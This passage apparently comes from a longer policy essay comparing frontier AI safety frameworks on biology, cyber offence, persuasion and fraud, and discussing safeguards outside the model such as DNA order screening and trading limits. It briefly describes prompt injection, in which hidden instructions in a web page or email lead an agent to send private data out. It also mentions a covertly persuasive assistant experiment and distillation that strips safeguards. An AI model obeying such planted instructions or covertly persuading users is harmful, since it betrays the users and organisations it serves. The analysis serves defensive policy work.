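A serious objection to worst-case reasoning is that anyone can win the argument by imagining a larger disaster. Hacking has terrible worst cases too, and OpenAI warns of catastrophe if one person could break into military or industrial systems at will.

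The lead-time calculation supports starting early on biological defences without deciding how likely an attack is. Slow defences must begin well before the threat arrives, and many of them, such as faster vaccine development, would also help against natural epidemics. Repairs to a hospital's network need not be postponed, because they take different staff and far less time.

### Persuasion as a tracked danger

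Developers disagree most about persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) tracked it alongside hacking, CBRN weapons and model autonomy, but version 2 (April 2025) dropped it. Fortune (2025) reported that version 2's changes divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks.

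Version 2 tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

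Persuasion fits the last two poorly, since propaganda is old and most of the changes in opinion measured so far faded within months. But an election result stands for years, even after voters' opinions have changed back. The measurement requirement is a weaker objection than it was in early 2025, because researchers have since tested persuasion on tens of thousands of people.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, argues that measures such as monitoring for misuse after release suit influence operations better than tests of a model before launch. This fits the step labels, because if the bottleneck is reaching an audience, a test of the model alone will miss it, while monitoring may reveal thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's scaling policy also omits persuasion, and leaves non-catastrophic risks to the company's usage policy and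 its research on AI's effects on society.

However, developers can't monitor what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. A usage policy binds customers, so it offers little protection if the company itself wants to influence them, as in the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 as a critical capability level, meaning a level at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. A representative told Axios that the company had built new tests that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

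In such a study, as Google DeepMind (2026) describes it, researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model not explicitly instructed to do so. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour again. The study separates efficacy, meaning how well manipulation works, from propensity, meaning how readily a model tries it.

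Karnofsky also wanted to track persuasion, but his proposed threshold was a dramatic increase in the number of people a professional campaign could persuade per dollar. This measure usefully includes the cost of finding an audience. By the 2025 estimates of the cost per persuaded voter, chatbots were 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective as ordinary campaigning, which is a useful saving but hardly a dramatic one. Repeating the estimate with each generation of models would take far less work than a laboratory trial, so there is a good case for tracking persuasion even if monitoring remains the main safeguard.

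### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks, one that sets out the company's own priorities and one for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its scaling policy, from July, as current. The Google framework described here is version 3.1, from April 2026.

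The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might apply the chapter. The developer always assesses four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and then considers whether its model poses others.

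| Framework | Biology | Cyber offence | Persuasion | Fraud and market manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Helps novices make known threats; at the top level, helps experts make new ones or does all the work itself | Automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets; at the top level, breaks into many hardened systems unaided | Dropped in April 2025 | Not named |
| OpenAI, Governance | Three tiers with similar tests | Three tiers with similar tests | Named, but with no tiers yet | Not named |
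| Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | Not named |
| Anthropic, Scaling | Helps people with basic training make and use known weapons, or replaces rare experts in making new ones | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
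| EU code | Always assessed | Always assessed | Always assessed | Only if the developer identifies it as a further risk |

Anthropic's other document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, fills some of the gaps in its scaling policy. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the framework covered hacking, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control. A later summary by Anthropic adds harmful manipulation, so either the company widened the framework or the announcement left that risk out. Hacking has long been marginal in the scaling policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the 2024 version said only that cyber operations required "significant investigation".

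The biological thresholds mostly measure uplift, because a person usually has to do the physical work. OpenAI's cyber thresholds put more weight on autonomy, because a model can carry out an intrusion itself. OpenAI's top biological level also covers the case where a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the whole process without human help.

None of the company frameworks names financial manipulation, and some define severe harm in a way that makes it hard to include. The Preparedness Framework requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Governance Framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A market crash could meet that threshold, but thousands of separate scams would not count as a single incident, however much they cost in total. The Governance Framework's loss-of-control category does cover theft or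 extortion by a model acting on its own, but it would not cover a fraudster who uses a model deliberately.

The EU code's definition of manipulation covers attempts to influence important decision-makers as well as large populations, so deceiving the head of a central bank might qualify, but an ordinary romance scam would not. The August 2025 version of METR's draft listed economic security among its examples of wider risks, so it might have covered financial threats. The November version dropped those examples, though it still has the developer review risks to society as a whole.

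The frameworks also include part of the lead-time calculation. In METR's example, a developer estimates when its models will reach the next risk tier, and can compare the time left with the time it needs to prepare safeguards. That date may be uncomfortably soon. METR proposed an illustrative cyber tier for models that solve half the problems that take a typical expert eight hours. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six AISI tasks that were at least that long.

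OpenAI faced a similar deadline. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6 Astra reached that level for hacking in 2026, so OpenAI had less than two years to specify those safeguards.

### Safeguards outside the model

A chokepoint is a step outside the model where a safeguard can stop many attempts. The safeguard works even if the attacker's model is excellent, because better text alone can't complete the step.

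DNA order screening is the best-known example. Someone who wants to make an organism from its genetic sequence usually needs a company to manufacture the DNA. The company's software compares the order with known dangerous sequences, and staff can examine any match. The company can also check who the customer is and why they want the material. One check can stop an order that the other misses. SecureBio's test suggests that a capable agent can often get past the software, but a stranger with no laboratory may still fail the customer check. A trained biologist at a real institution would probably pass it, so the software matters more in that case.

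Screening is much weaker if a customer can keep trying. If each supplier stops 90% of dangerous orders, someone who can order only once has a 10% chance of success. Someone who can try ten suppliers has a 65% chance, assuming the suppliers share no information and their decisions are independent. Sharing refusals between suppliers or requiring every supplier to screen could therefore matter more than small improvements to the screening software.

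Identity checks at banks, phone companies and social platforms, by contrast, mostly raise an attacker's costs. Scam syndicates paid $70 to $100 for the documents behind a profile, so a thousand fake citizens would cost up to $100,000, which a rich syndicate could easily afford. But the referendum group from the earlier example needs about 1.4 million conversations. With a thousand accounts, each would have to talk to 1,400 voters, and a platform could notice that much activity. Identity checks therefore help most when the platform also limits how many strangers one account can contact.

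In financial markets, a broker can use ordinary software to check orders before they reach the exchange. The software can reject an order that is too large, too far from the current price or likely to trade with another order from the same customer, and it can stop an account from trading once it has lost more than a set amount. As in the market simulations, these limits have to work whatever the model outputs.

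Limits on single accounts do little when many accounts act together, so somebody also has to monitor the total across accounts. If the 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood could each sell up to $10,000 of shares, they could sell $1.5 billion at once without any of them exceeding its limit.

### When every step is text

Receiving the ransom is the only step of the hospital extortion that needs more than text. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can make that step harder. A spy or saboteur does not need a ransom, so this defense does not work against them. Defenders must instead fix the systems that attackers target, or restrict who can use the most capable models.

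Patching software flaws faster is the more durable of these measures because it works whichever model the attacker has. Meserole describes AI systems that look for flaws as an attacker would, then write and test the patches. Agents can also sort through security alerts and rewrite old programs in safer languages. But in the earlier hospital example, installing the patch was the slow part. To stay ahead of the attacker, the hospital would have to install it within two days instead of 20, which may require spare machines and more technicians. For a small hospital, paying for these could reduce the risk more than a better tool for finding flaws.

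Defenders can also build chokepoints into their own software. Meserole points out that AI agents are dangerous when they combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages outside the organisation. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email and get such an agent to send the data out. Ensuring that no single agent has all three makes this attack much harder, but it also makes the agents less useful.

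Model access rules are meant to give defenders the best tools before attackers have them. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, including some that is harmless. OpenAI runs a similar programme. Under these rules, a step that would otherwise need only text also requires an approved account.

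There are several ways around the new barrier. Criminals buy resold accounts, and open-weight models reach a given level of capability some months after closed ones. Meserole also warns of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. When done without permission, this can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

Competition between developers can weaken the rules too. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company does this, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them.

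Access rules therefore delay these threats, probably by about half a year at the current pace of open models. A hospital that needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system would still be three months late, even if it started on the day the closed model came out.
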